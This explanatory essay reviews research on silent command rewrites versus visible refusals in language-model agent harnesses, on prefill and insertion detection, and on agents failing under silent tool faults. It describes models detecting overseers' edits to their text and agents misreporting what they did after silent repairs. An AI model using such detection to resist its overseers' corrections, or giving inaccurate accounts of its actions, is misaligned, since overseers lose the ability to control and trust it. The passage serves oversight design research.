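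In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that can't identify a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". It then treats its guess as evidence and repeats the claim with more confidence. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes this kind of error. Ortega and colleagues' remedy needs an expert to show what they would have done at each step, whereas retraining needs only the model and its environment.

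Silent overrides can undo the benefit of retraining. Suppose a model picks the box with the prize 50% of the time. An overseer who knows where the prize is corrects half of the model's wrong choices, and the log records the corrections as the model's own. The opened box then contains the prize 75% of the time. A model retrained on this log will expect to find the prize 75% of the time when it opens a box unsupervised, but it will still find it only 50% of the time.

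Language models act on text that someone else has placed in their reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the experimenters stopped a model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was the correct one. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form did not have this effect. The experimenters didn't test the same sentence attributed to another speaker, so the results don't show how much of the effect depended on the sentence seeming to be the model's own.

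Models sometimes detect such insertions, though unreliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as a model's answer, and the model later called it an accident. When he first added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity, the model accepted the word as intended. This resembles the brain's use of a copy of its own commands. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also reports that language models recognise and react to their own text after the training that follows pretraining, as Douglas and colleagues' account would predict.

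In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters inserted answers into a model's earlier turns, then asked the model whether all of its text was genuine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of inserted answers that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms. Models also often moved back toward their usual behaviour. A developer who rewrites a model's words therefore can't assume that the model will miss the change or that its effect will last.

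### Refusing a command or rewriting it

When a language-model agent issues a command that its developers don't want to run as written, they can refuse it and tell the agent, or change it and run the changed version. *Handle approvals and user input*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its model Claude, describes both options. A refusal comes with a message that Claude can use to try something else. With the option "Approve with changes", Claude sees the result but "isn't told you changed anything". The guide suggests this option for cleaning up the details of a command or limiting what it can access.

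The guide's sample code shows how a harmless rewrite could cause a planning error. It redirects shell commands from the folder "/tmp" to "/tmp/sandbox", but leaves Claude's other tools alone. If a shell command saves a file and Claude then looks in "/tmp" with the separate file-reading tool, it won't find the file. Claude might also tell the user the wrong location. The rewrite is harmless only if the same redirection applies to everything that depends on the command.

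No study seems to have compared refusing and silently rewriting the same commands. The nearest evidence comes from faulty tools, since a tool that returns a plausible answer to a different question puts the agent in much the same position as a silent rewrite. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials with faulty tools. The agents recognised the problem 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. Prompting them to check every result did not close this gap. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

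Unnoticed errors spread into later steps. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long plans with many tools, found that agents reused the false value in 42.2% of the steps that followed a silent failure, but never reused an error message. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that recovery rates were about 37% lower after silent failures than after explicit errors. The changed result was bad for the task in all these tests, so they probably overstate the harm from a well-chosen rewrite.

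Telling the agent that something is wrong may not be enough to change its answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had agents count the records in a catalogue that met certain conditions, while the catalogue's software mishandled some of those conditions. Their check compared counts that had to add up. For example, out of 400 records, the number that meet a condition and the number that don't must sum to 400. The table gives averages for seven models.

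| What happens when the check fails | Wrong answers with a fault (%) | Correct answers without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 84.9 |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| The agent gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 83.5 |
| The software withholds the count | 1.7 | 84.9 |

The agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but most agents still gave the number. Permission to abstain helped much more, although the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the count worked for every model, but mostly because the agents didn't answer. For overrides, this suggests that a notice attached to a rewritten command should also include what the agent can do about it.

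A visible refusal works better with a reason. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five models on customer-service tasks with a filter that checked every command against formal rules. Some agents learned only that a command had not run, while others also learned which rule it broke and got a hint. The reasons cut the number of blocked commands from 983 to 719, because the agents repeated themselves less. They also raised the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success was 68.9% with bare refusals, 70.9% with reasons and 72.7% with no filter, though the difference between the first two could be due to chance.

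Other systems give the agent another chance after rejecting a command. The filter in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) lets the agent revise the command a fixed number of times, then blocks it permanently and alerts a person. The filter in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) has the agent either refuse the user's request or propose a safer command, which the filter also checks.

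Rewriting a command can replace only a minority of refusals. Of the 1,613 commands that broke Sankar and colleagues' rules, only 252 did so because of values the agent had filled in. The others needed an earlier step, the customer's approval or a different tool, or should not have run at all. An automatic search found a permitted version for 88 of those 252, typically within 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran this search on stored logs, so no agent has yet worked with the repairs.

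One of their examples shows why the agent would need to know about a repair. An account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the agent proposes to spend another 70, and the search reduces this to 40. If the repair is silent, the agent will probably tell the customer that it spent 70 and may plan its next steps as if it had.

Silent rewriting may also give a model some reason to doubt results that nobody has changed. Anthropic's guide is public, so a model could learn from it that developers sometimes change commands without saying so.

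Visible refusals also make training simpler. The agent issues a command and receives a refusal, so the log can pair the original command with what followed, and there is no substitute action to credit instead. Replacing the command and notifying the agent lets more of the work continue, but the log must then include the original command, the command that ran, and the notice the agent read before its next step.
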